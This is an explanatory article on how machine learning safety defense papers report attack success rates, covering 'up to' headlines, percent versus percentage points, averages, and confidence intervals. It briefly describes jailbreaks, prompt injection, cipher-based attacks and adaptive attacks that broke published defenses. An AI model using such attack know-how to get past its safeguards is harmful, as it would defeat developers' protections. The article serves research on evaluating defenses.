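# Best-Case Reporting in Papers on Machine Learning Safety Defenses

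## What a defense paper claims and how it is measured

Best-case reporting is the practice of presenting the most favorable of several available results as if it represented all of them, whether or not anyone intends to mislead. In AI safety research, these results often concern defenses. A defense is a change to an AI model, or to the software around it, meant to stop people from making the model do harm. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), classified 63 distinct defenses against jailbreaks alone, along with 116 distinct attacks.

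A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give its user help that the developer wanted it to refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. One defense is a filter that reads each prompt and reply and blocks the dangerous ones. A prompt injection is an instruction that a third party plants in a web page or email that the model will read while working for someone else. One defense against this puts markers around the text that the model should trust. Unlearning is a defense that removes dangerous knowledge from the model. Developers train the model until it can no longer produce, for example, the details of a dangerous pathogen, so that an attacker who gets past other defenses still gets nothing useful.

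Most papers that propose defenses claim that attacks that used to work on the model now work less often. The general word for this is robustness. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the official vocabulary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses the term for a system's ability to withstand attack.

### From an attack to a percentage

The usual measure is the attack success rate, or ASR. To get one, researchers start from a list of harmful requests. The list is short: Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, put the typical size at 100 to 500 prompts. An attack turns each request into something the model is more likely to answer, for instance by adding a string of text at the end or by rewriting the request in code. The model replies, a judge decides whether the reply counts as a success for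 the attacker, and the ASR is a simple share:

ASR = 100 × (requests on which the attack succeeded) ÷ (requests tried)

The researchers run the attack on a set of requests, once without the defense and once with it. "60 to 6" means that the attack worked on 60% of the requests without the defense and 6% with it.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name "attack success rate" is slightly misleading. An ASR is normally the share of the attacker's goals that are achieved, and the attacker may make many attempts at each goal. Suppose an attacker tries each of 10 requests 50 times and gets one harmful reply to each request. The ASR is 2% if it counts replies and 100% if it counts goals. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) therefore asks authors to state which they counted.

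The judge can be a person, a rule that searches the reply for phrases like "I can't help with that", or another language model with grading instructions. Judges disagree, sometimes badly. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the judge from the standard it stands in for, which might be an expert's ruling on whether a reply breaks the company's policy. They also write that a standard can be precise but worthless, such as one that defines a harmful reply as any reply containing the word "hibiscus".

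An ASR also has to be compared with a baseline, which can be the same model without the defense, a simpler defense, or a rival one. Recent models refuse many harmful requests unaided, so a low ASR with the defense on may owe little to the defense. Mia and colleagues argue that the gain over the undefended model is what matters. That gain can be negative, as in *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026), where a defense that rewords each prompt before the model answers did worse than no defense on most of the models tested.

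A filter that blocks every message has an ASR of zero but is useless, so the false refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that the defended system refuses, matters too. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) report that their jailbreak filter flagged 0.05% of real traffic, against 0.38% for an earlier version. Some of the flagged traffic was presumably harmful, so the share flagged wrongly should be slightly lower. Beyer and colleagues find that few defense papers address false refusals thoroughly. Many test whether the model has kept its general abilities but not whether it has started refusing harmless requests.

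### The attacker in the test

How often attacks succeed depends on the attacker. A threat model states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defense, because without one the defense's claim is often either impossible to disprove or trivial to disprove. The attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box access, where they can inspect the model's parameters, to black-box access, where they can only send inputs and see the outputs. In both cases, the paper recommends assuming that the attacker knows how the defense works, since its design is unlikely to stay secret. For language models, what the attacker can do depends largely on how many attempts and how much computing power they have.

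In older work on image classifiers, a defense claim can be precise. A typical one, as Carlini (2024) words it in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, is that a classifier of handwritten digits stays 95% accurate when an attacker may change each pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Anyone can test this claim by looking for a counterexample. Claims about language models are usually less precise. Chouldechova and colleagues complain that studies go straight from a vague notion of "safety" to a set of prompts, a judge and attack success rates, with little explanation of what the numbers measure.

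Attacks are either static or adaptive. A static attack is fixed in advance and is often a list of jailbreak prompts that worked on some model a year or two earlier. In an adaptive attack, the attacker studies the defense, tries something, and adjusts based on the result. Carlini and colleagues consider tests against attacks that ignore the defense to be of "very limited utility", and later results support this view. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks on 12 published defenses and got past all of them, though most had reported ASRs near zero.

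Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, list what a safety test has to specify before anyone can interpret it: what counts as harmful, what access the attacker has, how many attempts the attacker gets, how the judge scores replies, how much worse the defense makes the system for harmless users, and the exact version and settings of the system. If any of these is missing, they warn, two similar ASRs may measure different things. For example, the defense in *Peer Pressure* (2026) lowered ASR from 36.0% to 4.6%, and an earlier defense by Wen and colleagues had lowered it from 36.5% to 2.3%. Although the starting points were nearly identical, the two tests differed in what they scored, the set of requests, the judge, and whether the defender could retrain the model, and the paper declines to rank the two defenses.

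### Best-case reporting, fraud and error

A defense paper usually reports a table of ASRs, in which each cell gives the result for one model against one attack. Each result depends on a configuration, which consists of the model version, settings, dataset, attack, scoring rule and random seed. ASRs can vary widely between cells even without a defense. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), the GPTFuzzer attack succeeded 79% of the time on one undefended model and 1% of the time on another.

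The defense by Wen and colleagues shows how much the choice of cell can change a reader's impression of a defense. The fall from 36.5% to 2.3% was for attacks made in a single message. For attacks spread over several turns of conversation, the figure fell only from 94.9% to 85.4%. Wen and colleagues reported both results, so *Peer Pressure* could quote them.

Every number in a best-case report can be correct, which distinguishes it from fabrication, defined in the US Office of Research Integrity's *Introduction to RCR* (responsible conduct of research) as making up data or results. The distinction from falsification is less clear, because the federal definition includes "omitting data or results such that the research is not accurately represented". A paper that prints its whole table and puts the best result in the abstract gives a flattering summary but an accurate record. A paper that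 prints only one of twelve results is much closer to falsification, and a reader usually can't tell that the other eleven exist.

Honest error also differs from best-case reporting, where the reported number is correct and the problem is what it represents. The federal definition of misconduct, in the version published by Northern Kentucky University (NKU), explicitly excludes honest error. Carlini's 2024 post describes an example. A paper at a leading security conference claimed over 60% accuracy on handwritten digits when the attacker could change each pixel by 0.5. This is impossible because the attacker can turn every image into the same gray square, and a classifier choosing among ten digits can then do no better than 10%. The evaluation code had a bug, and changing one line brought the accuracy down to 0%.

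The favorable choice can enter at five places:

- The headline, meaning the figure that the title, abstract or press release repeats, such as the largest reduction in the table with "up to" in front of it.
- The configuration. In *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), the same attack, prompts, defense and judge showed a significant benefit in three cells out of four or in none, depending only on which text filled one internal slot.
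- The baseline, when the defense stands next to an unusually weak model or a badly tuned rival.
- The attacks, if the authors test only those that the defense was likely to stop.
- The scoring, where the judge, the cutoff for "harmful" and the number of attempts are all open to choice.

Failing to report variance hides all five. A score measured on 100 requests will shift by several points if someone repeats the test with 100 others, so the best score in a table may be partly due to luck. Readers cannot see this without error bars, which papers usually omit. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 articles on AI benchmarks in general, of which 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Beyer and colleagues likewise call such estimates rare in safety evaluations.

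### Opposite incentives

A defense paper looks better when the attack success rate (ASR) is low with its defense switched on, and an attack paper looks better when the ASR is high. Because the measure leaves the same choices open in both kinds of paper, the same unspecified choice can lower the ASR in a defense paper and raise it in an attack paper.

The choice of attack settings can greatly change the reported success rate. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) studied bijection learning, an attack that teaches a model a cipher through worked examples and then sends the harmful request in that cipher. The attack was run at 36 settings on the same 100 requests against Mistral-7B, a small open model. Its success rate averaged about 16% across settings, with a high of 81%, and at 15 settings it never worked. The 81% came from a setting in which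 the cipher left all 26 letters unchanged, and the highest rate among settings that encoded anything was 28%. An attack paper could quote the 81%, while a defense paper could test against one of the 15 settings where the attack always failed and report a success rate of zero for a defense that does nothing.

The scoring method can also favor the attack or the defense. Counting every reply without a refusal phrase as a success raises the ASR and makes an attack look strong, while requiring complete, usable instructions lowers it and makes a defense look strong. The effect on a defense paper is a bit more complicated, because the paper has to show a drop in ASR and so also benefits from a high ASR on the undefended model.

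Defense papers need broader evidence than attack papers. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, writes that claims for a defense are "implicitly universal", while claims for an attack need only be "existential". One successful setting is enough to show that an attack works, and a real attacker would pick that setting too. Quoting an attack's best result is therefore misleading only if readers take it as typical. A defense's best result is much weaker evidence because the attacker chooses the setting.

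Zhang concludes that the field holds defenses to a stricter standard than attacks, and that few defenses can meet it. This seems right about what critics ask for, but it is harder to square with the published defenses that Nasr and colleagues broke. Outsiders can't be counted on to correct the record either. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) predicted that many researchers would lack the resources or the incentive to re-test language model defenses, because attacking large models is expensive. Nasr and colleagues did re-test them later that year, but their team included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

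Some papers report more than their best results. *AlcaTRAz* (2026) tests its defense on 33 models and reports that 26.9% of the replies to malicious prompts still fall in the most harmful band with the defense on.

### An invented results table

The defense, the three models and the figures below are invented, but the table is laid out like an ordinary results table in a defense paper. Each cell gives the ASR in percent on 100 harmful requests, first for the undefended model and then for the defended one.

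| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | Attack 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 → 6 | 50 → 30 | 40 → 36 | 20 → 18 |
| Model B | 80 → 40 | 70 → 49 | 50 → 45 | 30 → 30 |
| Model C | 40 → 20 | 30 → 24 | 20 → 20 | 10 → 12 |

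## Reading the headline figure: "up to", relative reductions and averages

Every headline below describes the invented defense in the table above, and every one is arithmetically correct.

| Headline | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|
| "Cuts attack success by up to 90%" | Model A, Attack 1: 60 to 6 |
| "Cuts average attack success by 34%" | Mean ASR over the 12 cells: 41.7 to 27.5 |
| "Cuts average attack success by 14 percentage points" | The same two means, subtracted |
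| "Cuts attack success by 24% on average" | Mean of the 12 separate reductions |
| "Typically cuts attack success by 15%" | Median of the 12 separate reductions |
| "Can raise attack success by 20%" | Model C, Attack 4: 10 to 12 |

The first figure would probably appear in the abstract. Someone who read only the abstract would think the defense stops nearly every attack, but in half of the cells the attack success rate (ASR) fell by at most a tenth, did not change or rose.

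### What "up to" asserts

An author who writes "up to 90%" asserts that at least one tested case reached 90% and none went higher. The phrase doesn't set a minimum for the other cases. In a table of 12 cells where the defense never does harm, the average reduction could be anything from 7.5% (one cell at 90% and eleven at zero) to 90% (all twelve at 90%). If the defense sometimes does harm, as it does on Model C, the average could be lower.

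Adding a model or an attack to the table can raise the "up to" figure but can't lower it. A paper that tests 50 combinations of model and attack will therefore tend to have a larger headline figure than one that tests five, even for the same defense, and some of the difference will be due to chance.

Other parts of computer science have objected to "up to" for years. In 2018, SIGPLAN, the programming-languages group of the Association for Computing Machinery, published a checklist for experimental papers. One of its examples of a misleading summary is a paper that measures speedups of 4%, 6%, 7% and 49% and reports "up to 49%". The median speedup is 6.5%. The mean is 16.5%, more than twice as large as three of the four results, so reporting the mean instead of the maximum wouldn't help much. The checklist recommends reporting the full distribution.

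### How readers take it

This would matter little if readers discounted the phrase "up to". The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) commissioned an experiment to test whether they do, alongside its investigations of five companies that made energy-savings claims about the replacement windows they sold.

Hastak and Murphy (2012), in *Effects of a Bristol Windows Advertisement with an "Up To" Savings Claim*, describe 360 interviews with homeowners in shopping malls in five parts of the United States. Each person saw one of three versions of a real window advertisement, chosen at random. The first promised savings of "up to 47%" on heating and cooling bills. The second was identical but left out the words "up to". The third kept them and added a box at the bottom saying that the average owner saves about 25%. The interviewer then took the advertisement away and asked questions about it. Sixteen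 people couldn't identify the product and dropped out.

| | "Up to 47%" | "47%" | "Up to 47%", with the 25% average |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who stayed in | 114 | 115 | 115 |
| Recalled the claim as a plain 47% | 45.6% | 58.3% | 36.5% |
| Thought the ad implied that at least half of users save about 47% | 48.2% | 40.9% | 46.1% |
| Mean estimate of the average saving | 37.1% | 38.2% | 36.2% |

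The words "up to" lowered the mean estimate by about one percentage point. More surprisingly, adding a box that stated the average lowered it by only about one point more. About 26% of the people who saw the box estimated 25%, compared with 6% of those who saw "up to" alone, and fewer of them guessed between 45% and 50%. But only 30 of the 115 who saw it could later recall both the box and its figure.

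The FTC took the results as support for a strict rule that an advertiser who says "up to" should be able to show that customers are likely to get the maximum under normal circumstances. The invented defense would fail that test because it reaches 90% in only one cell, and its next best result is 50%.

It is uncertain how far these findings carry over to research papers. The participants were shoppers who had glanced at an advertisement and had no results table to consult. A reviewer of machine learning papers might be more suspicious, although many people who cite a defense have presumably read little beyond the abstract. The experiment was also fairly small. With about 115 people per version, two percentages near 50% have to differ by about 13 points to be statistically significant. The gap in plain recall between the "47%" and "up to 47%" versions was 12.7 points, just below that threshold,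 so "up to" may well have some effect that a larger experiment would detect. Even with "up to", the mean estimate was about 12 points above the average in the box.

British regulators had the same problem with broadband advertising. Under the old guidance, a company could advertise "up to" a given speed if at least 10% of its customers could get it. Research by the Advertising Standards Authority found that most consumers expected to get the advertised speed or something close to it. CAP and BCAP, the committees behind the UK's advertising codes, therefore changed their guidance from 23 May 2018. At least 50% of customers should now be able to get the advertised speed at peak time, between 8 and 10 pm, which in effect makes it the median, and the advertisement should call it "average".

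The committees also considered a range, from the 20th to the 80th percentile of customers' speeds. They decided against it partly because people tend to overestimate where in a range they will fall. The guidance is a recommendation, so a company may use another basis, but it must justify that choice if somebody complains.

A few months later the consumer group Which? looked at how advertised speeds had changed since regulators gave up on "up to" claims. Its most dramatic figure, a 41% fall, became its best-known finding, and ISPreview's *Cheapest Advertised Broadband Speeds 41% Slower Since ASA Ruling* (2018) put it in the headline. The article stressed that the 41% applied only to the cheapest deals, and the average fall across all deals from the 12 biggest providers was 15%. Nobody's actual connection had slowed down. Computer Weekly's *Advertised broadband speeds dropping across UK* reported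 that basic packages had gone from "up to 17Mbps" to 10 or 11, a fall of 41% or 35%, and described the change as "up to 41% lower".

Dan Howdle, a telecoms analyst at the comparison site Cable.co.uk, said in the same article that the new median figure was perhaps more accurate but no clearer about what a particular household would get. That's a fair objection to any single number, including those reported for defenses.

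### Percent and percentage points

Write *b* for the ASR without the defense and *d* for the ASR with it. There are two ways to express the drop:

absolute reduction = *b* − *d*, in percentage points

relative reduction = 100 × (*b* − *d*) ÷ *b*, in percent

A fall from 60% to 6% is 54 percentage points, or a relative reduction of 90%. Authors often write both figures with a percent sign, so the reader has to check the table to tell which is meant.

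The relative reduction divides by *b*, so the same drop looks bigger when the starting ASR is lower. A two-point drop is a 2.5% reduction from an ASR of 80% but a 100% reduction from an ASR of 2%. On a list of 100 requests, either drop means that two replies changed. BCT, one of the two defenses tested in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026), lowered ASR from 12.2% to 0.0% on GPT-OSS-20B and from 63.2% to 51.0% on Qwen3-1.7B. Both are drops of 12.2 points, but the first is a 100% reduction and the second a 19% reduction.

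Ratios between two defenses work the same way. *SecurityLingua* (2025) presents its defense as "4 times better" than the next best. The average ASRs are 1% and 4%, a gap of three points, on models that averaged 35% with no defense. (The paper names Erase-and-check as the runner-up, but its own list gives that method 10% and IA 4%.) The ratio isn't necessarily misleading. If attackers make a million attempts, the difference between 4% and 1% is 30,000 harmful replies, and a company that has to deal with them would care about the ratio. Someone choosing a defense for a small internal tool might reasonably decide that both are good enough and pick the cheaper one.

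Some papers report a difference in percentage points even when the relative reduction would sound more impressive. *Antibody* (2026), on a defense against harmful fine-tuning (further training that removes a model's safety behavior), reports an average harmful score of 7.04%, "over 8 percentage points" lower than the runner-up's. That is a relative reduction of more than 50%.

A reader can't tell from either unit how much risk is left. A 90% reduction leaves an ASR of 6% if the model started at 60% and 0.2% if it started at 2%. *Systems Benchmarking Crimes*, a well-known list of bad habits in performance measurement by the operating-systems researcher Gernot Heiser, includes "Relative numbers only". Papers can avoid this problem by reporting the rates before and after the defense. "From 60% to 6%" is about as short as "by 90%", and a reader can work out both reductions from it.

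The relative reduction is also undefined when *b* is zero. If a defense raises ASR on a model that had refused every attack without it, no percentage can express the increase, so a summary of relative reductions would have to omit a case where the defense did obvious harm. The increase can still be expressed in percentage points, which *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) uses. It plots the ASR that remains under each defense against a dashed line for the undefended model. A red bar marks any defense with an ASR above the line, such as paraphrasing the prompt on Mistral-7B.

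### Which average

The 34% and the 24% among the headlines are both averages over the same 12 cells. To get 34%, average the ASRs first and then work out the reduction. To get 24%, work out the 12 reductions first and then average those. If *r* is the relative reduction in a cell, the two calculations are:

reduction in the mean = Σ(*b* × *r*) ÷ Σ*b*

mean of the reductions = Σ*r* ÷ 12

The first calculation gives more weight to cells where attacks often succeeded before the defense was applied. The second counts a fall from 10 to 5 as much as a fall from 80 to 40. In the invented table, the first calculation gives the higher figure because the defense does best against Attack 1, which was also the most successful attack on every model.

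The opposite can easily happen, as it does with BCT, the defense with the two drops of 12.2 points. On the four models in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, BCT lowered the ASR from 12.2% to 0.0%, from 62.6% to 18.4%, from 63.2% to 51.0%, and from 73.5% to 14.3%. The mean of the four relative reductions is 68%, while the mean ASR fell from 52.9% to 20.9%, a 60% reduction. In the 68% figure, the 12.2-point drop on the first model counts for more than the 59.2-point drop on the last. The gap between the two figures isn't large here, but it could be much wider in a paper with several near-zero baselines, and an abstract could honestly report either figure as "the average reduction".

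Gains and losses can also cancel out in an average. In the invented table, the defense slightly lowers the ASR of Attack 4 on Model A and raises it on Model C, but the mean is 20% both with and without the defense. A reader who saw only the mean could conclude that the defense has no effect.

An average also depends on which attacks it includes. Without Attack 4, the median reduction would be 30% instead of 15%, and the reduction in mean ASR would be 39% instead of 34%. Heiser accepts that researchers sometimes can't run a whole standard benchmark suite, but calls it "totally unacceptable" to quote an overall average from the part they did run. The problem is worse for defense papers because jailbreak attacks have no agreed full suite. Any average ASR therefore covers only the attacks that someone selected, and the paper should list them next to the number.

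For some results, no average is a good description. *AlcaTRAz* grades replies from 0 to 10 for harmfulness and pools 849,321 replies for each of its two settings. Without the defense, the most common score is 10 (about 30% of replies). With it, the most common score is 2 (about 28%), but a second cluster remains at the top of the scale. A mean would fall between the two clusters and describe neither. The paper points out both peaks and gives the share of replies still in the top band, which is far more useful than a mean to anyone deciding whether to rely on the defense.

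### Two abstracts beside their tables

Two recent papers show how a headline can relate to the results behind it. They are separate projects, though both call their defense SafeSteer, have a first author named Zeng, and protect models that take images as well as text.

In *SafeSteer*, Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2026) score candidate next words for harmfulness while the model is writing and steer it toward the safer ones. They claim in the abstract that this can improve safety "by up to 33.40%". In a different paper also called *SafeSteer*, Zeng, Liang and colleagues (2025) adjust the model's internal activations instead, and claim to reduce the attack success rate "by over 60%". The figures below come from each paper's main table and compare the defended model with the undefended one.

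| | Zeng, Yang and colleagues | Zeng, Liang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Claim in the abstract | "up to 33.40%" | "over 60%" |
| Cells (models × tests) | 12 (3 × 4) | 24 (3 × 8) |
| Largest drop | 33.4 points | 97.5 points |
| Median drop | 4.9 points | 20 points |
| Smallest drop | 0 points | 0 points |
| Mean ASR over all cells | 14.2% to 5.8% | 37% to 4% |
| Highest ASR with the defense on | 30.4% | 12.5% |

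The abstract's 33.40% comes from a single cell of the results table. It is the drop in attack success rate for the model Qwen2.5-VL against FigStep, an attack that hides the harmful request in an image. The rate fell from 35.2% to 1.8%, so the figure is in percentage points, despite the percent sign. It is about seven times the median drop. On that evidence, the abstract looks like a clear example of best-case reporting.

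The 33.40% figure comes from the best result in the table, but it is given in percentage points, the least impressive of the available measures. The same result is a 95% relative reduction in attack success rate (ASR). Since the abstract refers to improving safety, the result could also have been reported as a 52% increase in safe replies, from 64.8% to 98.2%. A reader who takes "33.40%" for a relative reduction will underrate the defense on most of the table and overrate it in at least one important case. On LLaVA-1.5, an older model, ASR on the MM-SafetyBench benchmark fell only from 37.6% to 30.4%, a relative reduction of 19%.

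The low median also needs careful reading, because half of the 12 cells started below 4% and had almost no room to fall. The smallest "drop" is in a cell that was at zero before and after, so the cell at 30.4% is more worrying than the one with the smallest reduction.

Zeng, Liang and colleagues don't make clear what their headline "over 60%" refers to, and their table is a better guide to the results. As a relative reduction, the figure is true but low, because mean ASR fell by between 85% and 93% on each of the three models. As a drop in percentage points, it is too high, because the means fell by 57, 24 and 21 points. They also report that the defense lowers average ASR to 5.9%, which is the highest of the three defended means, so they are unlikely to have been looking for the most favorable number.

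A method can have the best average without winning on most tests. In the same table, SafeSteer has the lowest mean ASR of any method on Qwen2.5-VL, 3.7% against 5.0% for a rival called ETA, but it beats ETA on three of the eight tests, loses on three and ties on two. According to Oh (2026), this is a general problem with state-of-the-art claims in machine learning, because readers take them to mean that a method wins on most tasks, while a slightly better mean shows only that it is best on average.

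In some papers, it hardly matters which table cell the headline figure comes from. *Safety Anchor* (2026) tests its defense, SBR, against fine-tuning attacks on one model, with harmful examples making up 5%, 10%, 20% and 30% of the training data. Harmful scores were between 66.5 and 70.5 after ordinary fine-tuning and between 5.4 and 6.5 with SBR, a relative reduction of 91% or 92% at every share. "Up to 92%" would have been a fair summary of those results. For DeepAlign, a rival defense in the same table, the reduction fell from 76% at the lowest share of harmful data to 52% at the highest, so "up to 76%" would have left out a large drop.

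These papers are only examples and can't show how common the practice is. Nobody seems to have counted how many defense abstracts use "up to", or measured how far the figure that follows it usually is from the median of the paper's own table, though doing so would take fairly little work.

### When a maximum is the right figure

British broadband customers can reasonably go by the median speed because nobody is deliberately giving them the slowest line. An attacker, however, will use whichever attack works best against a defended model. The right figure for the damage an attacker can do is therefore the highest attack success rate (ASR) that remains under the defense, not the largest reduction in ASR.

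In the invented table, an attacker with all four attacks would use Attack 1 on each undefended model and succeed 60%, 80% and 40% of the time. With the defense on, the attacker would use Attack 3 on Model A and Attack 2 on Models B and C, and succeed 36%, 49% and 24% of the time. The defense cuts the attacker's best success rate by about 40% on every model. This is better than the 34% cut in mean ASR, so a worst-case reading doesn't always make a defense look worse. It also shows that the best attack on Model B still succeeds on about half of the requests, which readers couldn't learn from any of the six headlines.

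Even this figure makes the defense look better than it is if the attacker can try all four attacks on each request. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* defines an "ensemble" ASR for this case, the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeds. On the defended Model A, the ensemble ASR must be at least 36%, the rate for the best single attack. It could be as high as 90%, the sum of all four rates, if no two attacks succeeded on the same request. An ordinary results table doesn't contain enough information to narrow this range.

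A maximum is also fine for showing that something can happen at all. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) looks at steering vectors, which developers add to a model's internal activations to change its behavior in some respect. The paper reports that they can raise the success rate of jailbreaks by up to 57% or lower it by up to 50%, depending on the behavior the developer was aiming for. One clear case is enough to warn developers that a steering vector can weaken a model's defenses, and the abstract gives the extreme in both directions. (Whether those are percent or percentage points is, once again, not obvious.)

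"Up to" is also useful for reporting a defense's drawbacks. *Security--Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) tests defenses against prompt injection and reports that, on average, the weakest reduced obedience to injected instructions by 24.0 points and the strongest by 50.0. It also reports that fidelity failures, such as a model ignoring text it should have processed, rose by up to 42.0 points. Someone choosing a defense therefore sees both ends of the range for the benefit and the largest increase in failures, which is roughly the reverse of what most abstracts offer.

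## Working out the uncertainty that the paper leaves out

With the invented defense on, Attack 1 still worked on six of the 100 requests, and the 90% headline figure depends on that count. Another list of 100 requests might have given three successes, or eleven. Most papers would report only the attack success rate (ASR) of 6%. From that percentage and the number of requests, a reader with a calculator can work out much of the missing uncertainty.

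### From a percentage to an interval

The first step is to turn the percentage back into a count. If the count isn't a whole number (6.3% of 100 requests, for example), the figure is probably an average over several runs, or the authors dropped some requests, and it's worth finding out which.

The next step is the standard error, which measures how far the ASR would typically move if researchers repeated the test on fresh requests of the same kind:

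standard error = √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

Here *p* is the ASR as a fraction and *n* is the number of requests. For 6 successful attacks in 100 requests, the standard error is about 2.4 percentage points. Results that follow a bell curve fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate 95% of the time, so the usual 95% interval is 6% ± 4.7 percentage points, or 1.3% to 10.7%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) describes this method for tests of language models and suggests printing the standard error in parentheses under each score.

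The bell curve is a poor fit when there are few requests or when the ASR is close to zero, and both are often true of the best results in defense papers. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests with a known true rate. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, the mathematical basis for the bell curve.) With 100 questions, the "95%" intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. With 100 requests, the interval for an ASR of 3% or less extends below zero, which is impossible for a rate, except at exactly 0%, where the interval has zero width.

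Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a simple Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which dates from 1927. The Wilson interval keeps every candidate for the true rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed ASR, with the standard error worked out from the candidate instead of from the observed ASR. With *z* = 1.96, its two ends are:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

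| Result | ASR | Plain 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 in 100 | 60% | 50.4% to 69.6% | 50.2% to 69.1% |
| 6 in 100 | 6% | 1.3% to 10.7% | 2.8% to 12.5% |
| 2 in 100 | 2% | −0.7% to 4.7% | 0.6% to 7.0% |
| 0 in 100 | 0% | 0% to 0% | 0% to 3.7% |
| 30 in 500 | 6% | 3.9% to 8.1% | 4.2% to 8.4% |

The choice of interval hardly matters at 60%. At 6%, the plain interval makes the defense look better than the evidence supports, because its upper end is nearly two percentage points too low. The last row shows the effect of testing more requests. Halving the width of an interval takes roughly four times as many.

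The headline 90% reduction is uncertain too. If the six remaining successes were all among the 60 requests on which Attack 1 worked without the defense, the attack still works on 6 in 60 of them, with a Wilson interval of 4.7% to 20.1%. The reduction could then be between about 80% and about 95%.

Some papers use the bootstrap instead, in which a computer redraws the results at random thousands of times and records how much the score changes. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) advises against it for tests with fewer than 100 items, and Bowyer and colleagues also found its intervals too narrow. For example, if all 100 attacks in a test fail, every redraw also contains 100 failed attacks, so the interval has zero width.

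### Zero successes

Many defense papers report at least one ASR of 0%. If the true rate is *p* and the requests are independent, the chance of no successes in *n* requests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest true rate that would produce no successes at least 5% of the time is therefore 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 3 ÷ *n*. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three, and its standard treatment is Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983).

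If an attack succeeds on 0 of 100 requests, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3%, so a defense that let through 0 attacks in 100 hasn't clearly beaten one that let through 3. AdvBench, a widely used list of harmful requests, has 520 of them, and 0 successes in 520 lowers the limit to about 0.6%. These limits come from the rule of three, which puts the whole 5% chance of error on one side. The Wilson interval allows 2.5% on each side, so its upper limit for 0 in 100 is higher, at 3.7%. Either method is fine as long as the paper names it.

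### What else could have come out differently

These intervals cover only the uncertainty from the draw of requests and from the randomness in the single reply to each. Miller treats the requests in a test as a random sample from an unlimited supply of similar ones. In practice, researchers write the requests or pick them from older lists, so the interval is better read as a minimum estimate of the uncertainty.

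The model's replies also vary from run to run. It may refuse a request once and answer it the next time, because it picks each word partly at random. Researchers can reduce this randomness by setting the "temperature" to zero, but Miller advises against doing so just to reduce noise, because the model then behaves differently from the one people will use. Setting the temperature to zero may also fail to remove the variation. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) cites earlier research in which accuracy at temperature zero still varied between runs, with a standard deviation of up to nine points, because of the computing infrastructure.

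If the defense involves training, as unlearning does, the random seed of the training run is another source of variation. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured this variation on 150 small models. For each of 25 sets of training data, they started from three base models that differed only in their seed. They then gave each base model the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order each time.

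Results from one model were a poor basis for predicting results from the others. When a single model's average rate of answering jailbreak prompts was used as the estimate for its set of training data, the standard error was 3.44 points, about as large as the real differences between the sets. When Chang and colleagues compared two sets using one model from each, the order was the reverse of the full comparison 23.4% of the time. They also ranked 91 jailbreak templates on each model. The best template on one model was still the best in 67% of cases when the safety training was repeated, but in only 27% of cases on a model from another pretraining run. Publishing the seed wouldn't solve this, because rerunning with the same seed produced models only slightly more similar to the originals than running with a new seed did.

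These models had a billion parameters, far fewer than commercial ones, and the automatic judge missed many refusals, so the exact figures may not carry over. A defense paper that compares one base model with and without the defense also avoids part of the problem, since both versions share a pretraining run. But the comparison doesn't show how much of the result depends on that particular run, or on the single training run for the defense.

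The invented table's 1,200 defended results come from only 100 requests, because all 12 cells use the same list. If that list happens to be easy to defend against, the defense looks better in every cell, and averaging the cells doesn't correct for that.

Authors who report error bars often get them by repeating the training with a few seeds and testing on the same requests each time. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, found that this captures one of the smaller sources of variance. They varied one source at a time on five ordinary machine learning tasks, with 200 runs for each part of the training procedure. Redrawing the data moved the scores most, and the random starting point of training generally accounted for less than half as much variance. Suppose three seeds of a defense give ASRs of 5%, 6% and 7% on the same 100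 requests. "6 ± 1" correctly describes the spread across seeds, but the standard error from the requests alone is about 2.4 points.

*Hidden Measurement Error* points out that testing more requests doesn't reduce the variation due to the wording of the prompt or the choice of judge. A very large test can therefore produce a narrow interval around a result that would have been different under another reasonable setup. The same problem arises when a paper runs several seeds and reports only the best.

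### Repeated replies and related requests

If a paper collects five replies to each of 100 requests, using *n* = 500 in the formula is wrong. As Miller explains, the formula assumes independent results, but a model that complied once with a request for a phishing email will probably comply with it again. In the extreme case, the five replies to a request always agree, and the four extra replies to each request add no information.

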